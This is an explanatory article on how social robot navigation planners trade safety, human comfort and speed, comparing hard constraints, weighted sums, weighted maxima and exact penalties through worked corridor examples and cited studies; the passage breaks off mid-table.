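# Hard constraints and weighted cost penalties for safety and social preferences in robot planners

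## Robot planners, safety and comfort: the basic concepts

A robot planner is the software that chooses a robot's path and speed, for example in a hospital delivery robot or a robotic wheelchair in a shopping mall. These robots must avoid hurting the people around them and should avoid making them uneasy, while still finishing their job. Researchers call this problem social robot navigation. The demands can conflict because the quickest way down a corridor may pass close to somebody's shoulder, and the most considerate way may be a long detour. Before a computer can resolve such conflicts, a designer has to express the demands mathematically. The designer can set a limit that no plan may break, include a penalty in a single overall score along with travel time, or rank the demands by priority. The choice affects what the robot does, sometimes in ways the designer did not intend.

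### How a planner chooses a motion

Many planners use model predictive control (MPC). The planner predicts where nearby people will be over the next few seconds, then compares candidate trajectories, each of which specifies a path and the speed along it. A cost function assigns each candidate a number, with lower numbers for better trajectories. The robot executes the first step of the best one, and the planner starts over with new sensor readings. Constant replanning matters because people change course, so a trajectory that was clear half a second ago may now lead straight into someone.

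Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, ran a planner of this type on two real robots, one in Michigan and one in Toulouse. Each robot shared a room 3.5 m square with two people who were building towers out of blocks. The planner looked 4.8 s ahead, sampled 2,000 trajectories on each pass, and replanned between 8 and 50 times a second, depending on how long the prediction of human motion took to compute. Its cost function was a sum:

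cost = a₁ × (distance to the goal)² + a₂ × (entry into people's personal space) + a₃ × (crossing the edge of the workspace)

The factors a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. A weight multiplies one term of a cost function and so sets how that term trades off against the others. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest cost, because only their ratios matter.

Other planners do no search while the robot is moving. They apply a policy, typically a neural network that maps the robot's observations directly to an action. Reinforcement learning produces the policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The simulated robot acts, the simulator returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with a higher total reward become more likely. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based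 Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) uses a typical set-up. The robot observes its own position, velocity and goal, along with the positions of people within 5 m, and its action is a velocity. The reward is −10 for a collision and +10 for reaching the goal. On all other steps, the robot gains a little reward for getting nearer to the goal and loses a little for pushing further into people's space. Training runs for ten million steps.

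A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and it also contains the designer's weights. The practical difference between an MPC planner and a trained policy is when the robot's trade-offs become fixed. Changing a weight in an MPC planner can change the robot's behaviour on the next planning cycle, whereas a policy trained on one set of weights usually has to be retrained to use another.

### Safety and social preference

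Physical safety means no contact and no injury. Social preferences concern behaviour that people mind even when nobody gets hurt, such as a robot coming too close, cutting across their path or passing on the wrong side. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists safety as a minimal requirement, and comfort, politeness and compliance with social norms as separate principles. It defines comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress. Some social norms are pure convention, such as which side to pass on in a hallway, but a robot that follows the local habit gets into fewer standoffs.

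Much of the work on comfort rests on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, which the anthropologist Edward Hall founded in the 1960s. Francis and colleagues extend the "intimate" zone to 0.45 m from a person and the "personal" zone to 1.2 m. But Soualhi and colleagues put the same two boundaries at 0.25 m and 0.45 m, so their personal zone lies within the intimate zone used by Francis and colleagues.

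Avoiding collisions does not by itself make a robot's motion considerate, as two simulation studies illustrate. Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, tested two versions of an MPC planner in crowds. One treated pedestrians as ordinary obstacles, and the other gave each of them a personal space that extends further in front than behind. The robot's body overlapped somebody's personal space 22.84% of the time with the first version and 2.11% with the second. The crowds did not move identically in the two conditions, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Soualhi and colleagues found a similar effect with learned policies. Adding a social term to one network's reward cut the share of time the robot spent within 0.45 m of a person from 11.08% to 6.55%. Travel time rose by about 4%, and the collision rate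 fell only from 13% to 12%, so measuring collisions alone would have shown almost no effect.

Social costs entered robot planning in the 2000s. In their 2005 conference paper *Navigation in the Presence of Humans*, Sisbot, Alami and colleagues adopted an earlier distinction between "physical" safety, the absence of injury, and "mental" safety, the absence of fear, shock or surprise. They began with a user study in which a robot brought a television remote control to seated volunteers from the front, left or right. They expected the frontal approach to be the most popular because it kept the robot in full view, but only 6 of 38 volunteers preferred it, while 23 preferred the right.

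The planner from this work divided the floor into cells and gave each cell a cost. One cost rose with closeness to a person and reached out about 3 m around someone sitting and 2 m around someone standing. Another was high behind people's backs, where they could not see the robot, and a third discouraged the robot from appearing suddenly from behind a wall. The planner combined the closeness and visibility costs by a weighted sum or by taking the larger of the two, marked cells containing obstacles as forbidden, and searched for the lowest-cost path through the rest. Hard constraints for obstacles and cost penalties for people's comfort were thus used together from early on. Sisbot and colleagues called the closeness cost the safety criterion, which is a little misleading, because they made it depend on whether the person was sitting or standing on the grounds that seated people tolerate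 less closeness, and that sounds much more like comfort.

Safety and social preferences overlap. Half a metre of clearance, for example, keeps a person at ease and leaves the robot room to brake. But a planner may compromise further on preferences than on safety. Francis and colleagues describe a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor. For that robot, politeness matters less than arriving, but the urgency would not justify knocking over a patient.

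### The usual measures

Researchers compare planners by running them through many episodes, each of which is one trip from a start to a goal. The appendix to Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, gives exact definitions of the common measures:

- Collision rate is the number of episodes with at least one collision, divided by the number of all episodes.
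- Intrusion time ratio is the share of time steps in an episode at which the robot intrudes on the positions that people really go on to occupy, averaged over all episodes.
- Navigation time is the average time that the robot takes to reach the goal, over successful episodes only.

An intrusion is generally the robot's entry into a person's personal space or into the area where the planner predicts the person to be, but papers define it differently. Yao and colleagues check the robot against people's actual future positions, Soualhi and colleagues against circles of fixed radius, and Febbraro and colleagues against a region whose size depends on the relative speed of robot and pedestrian. Intrusion figures from different papers therefore can't be compared to judge which planner is more considerate.

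Average navigation time depends on whether failed episodes are included. *CoCoNav* (2026), a study of safe navigation in crowds, includes them. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in 12 s on nine trips out of ten and on the tenth stands still until a 50 s limit runs out. Its average navigation time is 12 s if only successes count, and 15.8 s if the failure counts at full length. Counting only successes makes a planner that fails on the hard cases look better, so that average is best read alongside the success rate.

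A common problem is freezing, in which the robot stops or dithers because its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. *TASC* (2026), a study of service robots in crowds, measures the timeout rate, which is the fraction of episodes that reach the time limit without ending in any other way, and describes it as the standard proxy for freezing. The proxy is rough because it also counts robots that time out on very long detours and misses a robot that freezes for six seconds and then recovers.

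The same planner can do well on one measure and badly on another. Yao and colleagues tested planners with 20 simulated people in an area 12 m square. ORCA, a classic rule-based method, had the lowest intrusion time ratio, 1.10%, but collided in 27.52% of episodes. The ratio measures only how long a robot intrudes, so it doesn't show whether an intrusion ends in a collision. SafeCrowdNav, a learned planner, took only about 13 s per successful trip but intruded 14.09% of the time. The best version of their own method, which trains a policy under a limit on intrusion, collided in 2.93% of episodes, intruded 2.72% of the time, and took 17.5 s per successful trip.

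Results like these depend heavily on which measures a paper reports. In *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) reviewed 85 papers that proposed navigation algorithms between January 2020 and July 2025. They found no agreed benchmark, and 38 of the papers used no social measure.

### Constraints and weights

A hard constraint is a limit that every acceptable plan must meet, however well the plan does in other respects. The usual mathematical form is to minimise one cost while keeping each of the others at or below its own bound. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) gives this form for robot motion. A plan that respects all the bounds is feasible. If no available plan does, the problem is infeasible, and the designer has to decide what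 the robot should do then.

A soft constraint is a limit that the planner may break, with a penalty added to the cost. The penalty normally depends on a slack variable, which measures how far the plan breaks the limit. One rule can have a soft part and a hard part. In the planner of Febbraro and colleagues, a slack variable between 0 and 1 governs the robot's separation from each group of pedestrians. At 0 the robot keeps its full distance, which includes everyone's personal space. As the slack rises, the robot may come closer, with some loss of comfort, and the cost grows with the square of the slack. At 1 the separation reaches a reduced minimum, which is a hard limit because the slack cannot exceed 1.

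Even a hard constraint applies only to the motion that the planner predicts, so a plan that meets every limit can still end in contact if a person turns unexpectedly. Febbraro and colleagues tested widening the required separation according to how wrong recent predictions had been. In 300 pairs of simulated runs past an erratically moving box, the wider margin cut runs with contact from 30 to 4 and added an average of 0.68 s to travel time.

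The most important difference between a constraint and a weighted penalty is that a constraint sets a limit on one quantity, while a weight sets the rate at which the planner trades that quantity against others. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes this point about training neural networks, and it applies equally to robots. A constraint is in the units of the quantity it limits, so anyone can check afterwards whether the robot kept to it, and anyone who relaxes it has visibly changed the requirement. How much intrusion remains under a given weight depends on which plans the surroundings allow, so the same weight may produce a considerate robot in a wide hall and a pushy one in a narrow passage. A designer who caps intrusion instead does not know in advance how many seconds the cap will add.

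### A robot in a corridor

A small invented example lets us compare the methods on the same problem. A robot must reach the far end of a corridor where a person is standing. It has three possible plans, and none involves contact, so the choice concerns only time and comfort. The intrusion score adds up how deeply and for how long the robot enters the person's personal space.

| Plan | Travel time | Intrusion |
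|---|---|---|
| A: straight past the person | 10 s | 6 |
| B: a wider arc | 13 s | 4 |
| C: a detour around the person's space | 15 s | 0 |

Some plans can be compared without deciding how much comfort is worth. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) defines one plan as dominating another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A plan that no other plan dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the set of all such plans is the Pareto front. Moving from one plan on the front to another always makes at least one objective worse.

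All three corridor plans are on the front. No plan dominates A, because A is the fastest, and no plan dominates C, because C intrudes least. A is faster than B but intrudes more (6 against 4), and C intrudes less than B but takes 2 s longer, so neither dominates B. A fourth plan that took 14 s with an intrusion of 5 would not be on the front, because B is both faster and less intrusive, and any designer who values speed or comfort would prefer B.

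The Pareto front narrows the choice of plans, but picking one from it still requires deciding how much comfort should count. People's reactions to real robots suggest that this decision matters. At the Toulouse site of the study by Stratton and colleagues, faster and more direct robot motion was associated with higher discomfort scores.

Suppose the designer of the corridor robot sets a hard constraint that intrusion must be at most 4. This rules out plan A, which has an intrusion of 6. Plans B and C both meet the limit, so the planner chooses B, the faster of the two. Any limit from 4 up to just under 6 gives the same result. A stricter limit leaves only C, and a limit of 6 or more also allows A.

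A designer who prefers a weight would instead set how many seconds of delay one unit of intrusion is worth. The planner would convert each plan's intrusion into seconds, add it to the travel time, and choose the plan with the lowest total. This method can't produce all three plans, because no weight makes the planner choose B.

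## Adding safety and comfort to one weighted cost

The corridor robot's weighted cost is a small example of a weighted sum, the most common way to combine several objectives in robot planning. Suppose a plan has costs f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, such as travel time, intrusion and energy use. The designer picks weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest value of

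cost = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

With a weight of 1 on time, the corridor robot's cost is

cost = travel time + w × intrusion

where w is the price of one unit of intrusion in seconds.

### Why weighted sums are popular

A designer can add an objective to a weighted sum without changing the planning software. For example, a program that finds the shortest route through a network of waypoints can instead minimise a weighted sum of length and closeness to people if each link is assigned that combined cost. Ramirez and colleagues give similar reasons for the popularity of weighted sums in training neural networks. Standard training code can minimise the sum directly, and each step takes about as much computation as it would without the extra terms.

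A weighted sum also returns a plan whenever the robot has any candidate. Suppose a second person enters the corridor, and every route now has an intrusion of at least 5. A hard limit of 4 rules out every route, but the weighted cost still scores each one, and the robot takes the best. This is reasonable for comfort, because squeezing past somebody may well be better than blocking the corridor. It is riskier for collisions, because a plan that involves contact also gets a finite score, and the robot will choose it if all the alternatives score worse.

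### Why no weight selects plan B

With the weighted cost, plan A scores 10 + 6w, plan B scores 13 + 4w and plan C scores 15. Plan A has the lowest score when w is below 5/6, and plan C does when w is above 5/6. Plan B beats A only if w is more than 1.5, because it takes 3 s longer and removes 2 units of intrusion. It beats C only if w is less than 0.5, because C removes the other 4 units for 2 s more. No weight meets both conditions, so plan B never has the lowest score.

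A designer who is willing to accept B's extra travel time for less intrusion should be even more willing to accept the further increase from B to C. But if the robot has to arrive within 14 s and should intrude as little as possible, B is the best plan available.

A graph of intrusion against travel time shows the same result. Plans with equal weighted cost lie on a straight line, and minimising the cost means sliding that line towards the origin until it touches the last available plan. At 13 s, a straight line from A to C passes through an intrusion of 2.4. Plan B has an intrusion of 4, so it lies on the side of the line away from the origin, in a dent that makes the Pareto front non-convex. If B had an intrusion of 2, it would lie on the side nearer the origin, and any w between 0.75 and 1 would select it. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) covers the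 extreme case in which the whole front curves away from the origin. A weighted sum can then reach only the two ends.

A dent also makes the robot's behaviour change abruptly. As w rises past 5/6, intrusion drops from 6 straight to 0. Small changes in the surroundings can have the same effect. At w = 1 the robot takes the detour, which scores 15 against 16 for plan A. If a parked trolley lengthens the detour by 2 s, plan A has the lowest score and the robot drives straight past the person. With a hard limit of 4 on intrusion, the robot would choose B in both cases.

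Ramirez and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the choice is continuous. In their example, the aim is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, which is between 0 and 1. We can think of x as how boldly a robot cuts past somebody. As x increases, the robot's travel time (cos x) falls from 1 to 0 and its intrusion (sin x) rises from 0 to 1. The best permitted choice is x = arcsin ε, where the intrusion equals the limit. For a limit of 0.6, the travel time there is 0.8.

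Now replace the limit with a penalty that has a coefficient c:

cost = cos x + c sin x

The second derivative of this cost is −cos x − c sin x, which is negative for every x from 0 up to π/2. The cost is therefore concave, and its minimum is at an end of the range. The cost is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is less than 1, the minimum is at π/2, where intrusion is highest. If c is more than 1, the minimum is at 0, where the robot does not intrude but is as slow as possible. If c = 1, both ends are minima. No value of c therefore puts the minimum at arcsin ε, whatever the limit ε.

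### How obstacles create dents in the front

This problem can arise in very simple surroundings. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives an example in which a robot has a fixed start and goal, with two obstacles in the way. The objectives are a short path and a large distance from the nearest obstacle. The robot can pass between the obstacles or go around them, but a path halfway between the two may hit an obstacle. Closeness to obstacles is therefore a non-convex function of the path. A weighted sum found only a small part of the Pareto front in this example, and trying more weights would not have helped.

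Wilde and colleagues also claim that, in general, if at least one objective is not a convex, continuous function of the trajectory, a weighted sum reaches strictly fewer Pareto-optimal trajectories than the weighted maximum, the alternative they recommend. This is too strong, because two identical objectives with a single lowest point have a front of just one trajectory, which both methods find even if the objectives are non-convex. Kalavadia and colleagues give a safer version, which requires the front itself to be non-convex. In a simulated workspace with obstacles used by Razzaq and colleagues, clearance and path length trade off along a convex front, so obstacles can make the front non-convex but don't always do so.

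### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

A weighted maximum scores each plan by its worst weighted objective. For the corridor robot this gives

cost = the larger of travel time and w × intrusion

At w = 3, plan A scores 18, plan B scores 13 and plan C scores 15, so the robot chooses B. It chooses B for any w between about 2.2 and 3.75, A below that range and C above it.

The method can reach any plan on the front if the weight is set so that the plan's two terms are equal. For B that weight is 3.25, which makes both terms 13. Any plan with a lower score would need a travel time under 13 s and an intrusion under 4. Such a plan would dominate B, which is impossible because B is on the front. However, a clearly worse plan can tie with B. At w = 3, a plan that took 13 s with an intrusion of 4.2 would also score 13. Wilde and colleagues therefore add a very small multiple of the ordinary sum,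 which settles ties in favour of plans like B.

If we accept the weighted maximum as the right measure, choosing a plan by weighted sum instead can make the result worse by only a limited factor. Kalavadia and colleagues proved that this factor is at most n, the number of objectives, when both methods use the same weights. In the corridor at w = 3, the weighted sum selects C, whose weighted maximum is 15, compared with 13 for B. The ratio is well below the limit of 2, although the two plans look quite different to the person in the corridor.

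How hard it is to minimise the maximum depends on the planner. For planners that adjust a continuous trajectory, Wilde and colleagues replace the maximum with an extra variable t, which the planner minimises while keeping every weighted objective at or below t. This is not fundamentally harder than minimising a sum. For planners that search a network of waypoints, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. A planner minimising a sum can keep only the route with the lowest sum to each waypoint, but one minimising the maximum has to store many partial routes. This is because a slower but less intrusive way of reaching a waypoint may turn out better once the rest of the route is known.

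Kalavadia and colleagues tested an exact search and their own approximate search with three objectives on maps of up to 1,500 waypoints. On the largest maps, the exact search took 84.5 s on average and the approximate search took 6.9 s. The approximate search's routes scored 2.7% worse than the best on average. Both searches are far too slow for a robot that replans several times a second. Wilde and colleagues' search is faster because it limits how many partial routes it keeps and estimates the distance still to go. It averaged under half a second on a map of 2,000 waypoints. A planner that only scores a list of candidate trajectories avoids this slow search, since a maximum is as easy to calculate as a sum.

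A designer still has to choose the weights in the weighted maximum, and Razzaq and colleagues object that it is unclear how the weights affect the resulting trade-off. The range from 2.2 to 3.75 is easy to work out for three known plans, but a designer cannot work it out for a corridor the robot has not yet seen.

### What weighted sums missed in simulation

Wilde and colleagues measured how much a weighted sum misses by drawing 200 random sets of weights for each of several planning problems and counting the distinct Pareto-optimal trajectories each method found.

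| Simulated problem | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Path around two obstacles | 9 | 17 |
| Car on a three-lane road with a human-driven car | 22 | 29 |
| Waypoint network, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 |
| Waypoint network, closest approach to an obstacle | 6 | 10 |

These counts can exaggerate the practical difference, because some of the extra trajectories are close to ones that the weighted sum also found. Wilde and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of all possible combinations of costs that at least one of the found trajectories dominates. The sum's coverage was slightly lower than the maximum's in the car problem (0.95 against 0.97) and much lower with the two obstacles (0.49 against 0.65). Kalavadia and colleagues saw a similar pattern with 2,000 random sets of weights in a cluttered indoor map. The sum found 15 distinct solutions with coverage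 of 0.68, and the maximum found 69 with coverage of 0.77. The routes that the sum could not find included those that passed between the obstacles.

Razzaq and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a planner that builds the whole Pareto front in one search. Their planner grows a tree of possible motions. In each small region of positions and velocities, it keeps a set of partial trajectories that do not dominate one another, whereas an ordinary planner keeps only the lowest-cost one. In their sixth case study, the objectives were path length and exposure to a high-cost zone. They ran the weighted-sum planner with 101 different weights for 30 s each, or 3,030 s in total, and ran their own planner once for 30 s.

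In a workspace with three kinds of route, all 101 weighted-sum runs produced either short routes through a gap or routes over a wall that avoided the high-cost zone. None produced the compromises in between, whereas a single Pareto search found routes of all three kinds. In a more cluttered workspace with car-like steering, the Pareto search found 124 distinct solutions and covered the Pareto front better than the 101 weighted-sum runs combined. About half of the weights led to the same solution because path length had a much larger numerical range than the other cost.

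All of these robots and cars were simulated, and none of the tests measured how people react.

### Penalising only the excess

Another way to reach plan B is to penalise intrusion only above an acceptable level. If that level is 4, the corridor robot's cost becomes

cost = travel time + w × (intrusion above 4)

Plans B and C have no excess, so they score 13 and 15. Plan A has an excess of 2 and scores 10 + 2w. Plan B therefore has the lowest score whenever w is above 1.5. The table compares the three kinds of cost, using one weight for each.

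| Plan | Weighted sum, w = 1 | Weighted maximum, w = 3 | Penalty on excess, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| B | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 |

This is a soft constraint, and a slack variable measures the excess. Unlike the weighted sum, a soft constraint with a large enough weight makes the robot behave exactly as it would under a hard limit whenever some plan meets the limit. When no plan does, the robot still gets a plan. Engineers call such a penalty exact.

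The weight needed depends on the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the designer relaxes the limit. Suppose the robot could also choose any path between A and B, saving 1.5 s for each extra unit of intrusion. Raising the limit from 4 to 4.1 would then save 0.15 s, so the multiplier is 1.5 s per unit. The robot gains by breaking the limit if the penalty is lower than this, and loses if it is higher. The same weight of 1.5 in the ordinary weighted sum does not have this effect. Plans A and B then both score 19, and plan C wins with 15.

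Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the general theorem for convex problems. If the weight on the excess is greater than the largest multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one, under some standard technical conditions. For an MPC planner, the weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over all the starting situations in which the limit can be met. Jerez and colleagues note that designers usually do not know this value and have to tune the weight. Tuning is easier than for a weighted sum because any value above the threshold works, but the threshold can change. For example, if plan B took 14 s, the corridor robot would need a weight above 2.

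The threshold can also be higher than the multiplier when the problem is not convex. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.75. If the penalty is c times the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.6, the total cost is 0.8 at the limit and 0.4c at the far end, where x = π/2. The limit has the lower cost only if c is greater than 2. With c between 0.75 and 2, small violations raise the total cost but a large one lowers it. A robot near obstacles could therefore stay out of someone's space until a completely different and much faster route through it becomes available.

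Many planners square the excess, which makes the cost smoother and easier to minimise, but very small violations then add almost nothing to the cost. On the continuous range of paths between A and B, an excess of e saves 1.5e seconds and adds w × e² to the cost, so the robot settles on an excess of 0.75/w. That is 0.075 with a weight of 10 and 0.0075 with a weight of 100. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states more generally that no finite quadratic penalty is guaranteed to enforce a constraint exactly. An excess this small hardly matters for personal space. It matters more for the robot's distance from a wall, though a designer can allow for it with a slightly larger margin.

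### The trouble with very large weights

Any weight above the threshold works in theory, but a very large one causes numerical problems. Many solvers improve a trajectory in small steps, using the slope and curvature of the cost. A very large weight makes the cost extremely steep in directions that break the limit and leaves it almost flat in others. A step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the flat ones, where the robot could still save time.

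Rounding adds to the problem. Near one billion, 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced 64 apart. If the penalty terms add up to one billion, travel times of 10 s and 13 s give the same total, and the planner cannot tell which plan is faster. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) uses this effect to find an upper bound on the weight, at the point where rounding erases changes in the original cost, because this bound may be easier to find than the exact-penalty threshold.

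*Square Root Gauss-Newton iLQR* (2026) shows a solver breaking down in this way on a simulated task where two robot arms carry a rigid object together. As the penalty grew, the standard versions of the solver eventually failed because a matrix they depended on was no longer usable. A more robust version kept running, but at penalties of 10¹⁵ and above, its 32-bit form produced meaningless results without an error message. For a robot near people, the silent failure is arguably worse, because an explicit failure can at least trigger a stop.

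Less extreme weights can be a problem too. *Differential Flatness-based Fast Trajectory Planning for Fixed-wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) reports tests of several obstacle-avoidance weights for a drone. With small weights, the planned path failed to avoid the obstacles. Large enough weights gave feasible paths, but weights that were too large made the solver spend more time reducing the penalty and less on the original objective. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* (2004) gives an example in which a large exact penalty harmed the motion of the controlled system itself. For instance, a robot that suddenly ends up inside someone's personal space might swerve sharply to get out, which could alarm the person more than a slower retreat.

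### Putting a price on collisions

Learned policies raise the same question about how large a penalty should be, and chance makes it harder to answer. Take a reward of +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision, the values that Soualhi and colleagues used. As a simplification, suppose that a collision ends the trip, that waiting earns nothing, and that the small rewards along the way cancel out. If pressing on has a probability p of ending in a collision, its expected reward is

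10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

This is better than waiting whenever p is below 50%. Few designers would accept that threshold as a written safety requirement. To make the robot wait at any risk above 1%, the collision penalty would have to be 990.

Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, looked for safe ranges for such weights. They warn that very large penalties can cause numerical instability and worse performance, while penalties that are too small no longer represent the original problem. They proved that a penalty only needs to be larger than the reward for reaching the goal, provided that the running costs of an acceptable trip never outweigh that reward and the robot gets no extra reward for merely approaching the goal. Without that extra reward, a robot that has not yet found the goal has little to learn from, so they trained on simpler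 versions of the task first. Their tests used simulated particles.

The theorem also assumes no random disturbances, which is a serious limitation for a robot among people. In the example above, a penalty of 11 is larger than the goal reward, but the robot would still continue toward the goal at any collision risk below about 48%.

### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers of neural networks should stop using fixed weighted sums for non-negotiable requirements. The cosine proof supports one of their three arguments, that the penalised problem may have different solutions from the constrained one. Another is that tuning the coefficients takes a lot of work, because developers often have to train a network, see what level it reaches, and try again.

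Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They wanted at most 50% of its connections to remain active, and accepted a result within one percentage point of that target. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly tried the middle of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, and reached 50.5% after five more training runs, seven in total. The experiment is good evidence that tuning takes repeated work. They also say that overshooting reduced performance, but the experiment is not good evidence that a bad guess does much harm, because accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

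A second experiment shows a clearer loss. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed coefficients between 0 and 100, and none gave an average of exactly 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75% but cut accuracy to 74%. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training reached 70% for 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable fixed coefficient.

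Neither experiment involved a robot. The tuning argument probably applies best to learned navigation policies, because they have to be retrained when a weight changes. With an MPC planner, the designer only has to watch the robot in enough encounters to see how a new weight changes its behavior.

Their remaining argument is about accountability. Lowering a coefficient weakens a requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. For the corridor robot, changing w from 0.9 to 0.8 looks like a minor adjustment, but it takes the robot from no intrusion to the most intrusive plan. A designer who uses weights could still publish a limit and test the robot against it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that developers can measure the level reached under a penalty, but object that the penalised problem includes no stated level to compare it with.

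They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, for objectives that developers want to trade against one another, or for quantities with no clear threshold. Much of what robot designers call comfort seems to lack such a threshold, since people do not suddenly become uncomfortable at exactly half a metre. They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations of a limit, so their criticism does not apply to the penalty on intrusion above 4.

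Ramirez and colleagues also answer the objection that fixed penalties are convenient and often work well enough. They reply that methods with adjustable coefficients can use most of the same training code, and that in their tests the methods added about 5% to training time in one task and under 2% in another. They add that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.

A harder objection is that constrained training can oscillate or fail to settle. In their cosine example, the simplest method with an adjustable coefficient did not converge until they added damping. They respond that with a fixed penalty, the difficulty is still there, but in choosing the coefficient. That is fair for the cosine problem, where no fixed coefficient works, but less convincing when a few trial runs are enough to find a good one.

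Finally, a network that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness. A robot may meet people who move differently from the simulated crowd, so limiting its average intrusion during training does not guarantee that the average will stay within that limit in a real hospital corridor.

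## Trading human comfort against speed by tuning weights

Most social navigation planners treat comfort as a soft preference with a weight, so the designer has to find a weight that keeps people comfortable without making the robot too slow to be useful. Tuning a single weight is rarely enough, because a real cost function contains several terms that affect people, and the effect of each weight depends on the other terms and on the building.

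### One reward, term by term

Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, published nearly all the numbers in their reward. They trained a policy in simulation for a small wheeled robot whose laser scanner sits at ankle height, where it detects people mainly as pairs of legs. On every step of 0.15 s, the reward includes these terms:

- Progress: α × (reduction in distance to the goal since the last step)
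- Time: −0.02
- Speed: +0.02 × v/v_max
- Smoothness: −0.5 × |change in turning rate|
- Comfort: −0.15 × max(0, 1 − d/0.5) × (1 + v/v_max), summed over people

Here α is another positive coefficient, v is the robot's speed, v_max is its top speed, and d is its distance in metres from a person's centre. Static obstacles have no such term, but hitting one ends the trip with a penalty of 30. The penalty is 50 for driving into a person who was visible ahead, 9 for running out of time, and 3.5 for any other contact with a person. The 3.5 penalty applies when someone walks into a stationary robot, but also when a moving robot clips somebody outside its frontal field of view, so the robot is penalized less for that collision than for running out of time.

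These numbers imply an exchange rate between comfort and delay. When the robot moves at top speed 0.4 m from someone, the comfort penalty is 0.06 per step. The penalty for standing still is 0.02 per step, so one step that close is penalized as much as three steps (0.45 s) of waiting. Beyond 0.5 m the comfort penalty is zero. Because the simulated pedestrians have a body radius of 0.4 m, the penalty applies only when the robot is almost touching them.

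A separate yielding term covers a wider area, a 90° sector reaching 1.5 m in front of the robot. When a person is in it, the robot loses 0.1 × u × v per step if it keeps moving and gains 0.1 × u if it has nearly stopped. The factor u grows from 0 at the edge of the sector to 1 at the robot's centre. Combined with the time penalty, this term can create a small incentive to stay stopped. With a person 0.75 m ahead, a stationary robot gains 0.05 from yielding and loses 0.02 for time, a net gain of 0.03 per step. The reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for running out of time presumably outweigh this incentive.

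### Penalties that grow with speed

Many comfort terms depend only on the robot's distance from people and add up over time. A robot that drives past someone at 1 m/s therefore receives half the penalty it would on the same path at 0.5 m/s, because it spends half as long nearby. The planner can reduce the discomfort penalty by making the robot drive faster, which the designer did not intend.

Vaglio and colleagues include the factor (1 + v/v_max) so that fast intrusions cost more than slow ones. On any single step, they do. But suppose the robot covers a short stretch of length L beside a person at constant speed. It spends a time L/v there, so the total penalty is proportional to

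(L/v) × (1 + v/v_max) = L/v + L/v_max

This total still falls as the robot speeds up, from 3L/v_max at half the top speed to 2L/v_max at full speed, so the factor weakens the incentive to hurry without removing it. A penalty per step proportional to v² would reverse the incentive, because the total for the stretch would then grow in proportion to v. The yielding penalty is proportional to v, so hurrying doesn't change its total, but the robot can turn the loss into a gain by almost stopping. Any slowing near people in this policy therefore probably comes more from the yielding term than from the comfort term.

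### What happens as the comfort weight rises

A variation on the corridor example shows how a comfort weight changes a robot's path. Suppose the direct route is 10 m long, the robot drives at 1 m/s, and the person stands in the middle of the route. The robot can swerve to pass at a distance of y metres, which adds about y²/5 seconds. Let discomfort be e^(−y²), a Gaussian curve that falls from 1 at the person's position to 0.37 at 1 m. The planner minimises

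cost = y²/5 + w × e^(−y²)

A hard limit keeps y at 0.5 m or more, and the wall keeps it at 1.2 m or less. Setting the derivative to zero gives y² = ln(5w), which applies when the resulting y is between these limits. The robot can also take the 15 s detour, which avoids the person altogether and has a cost of 5.

| Weight w | Passing distance | Travel time | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
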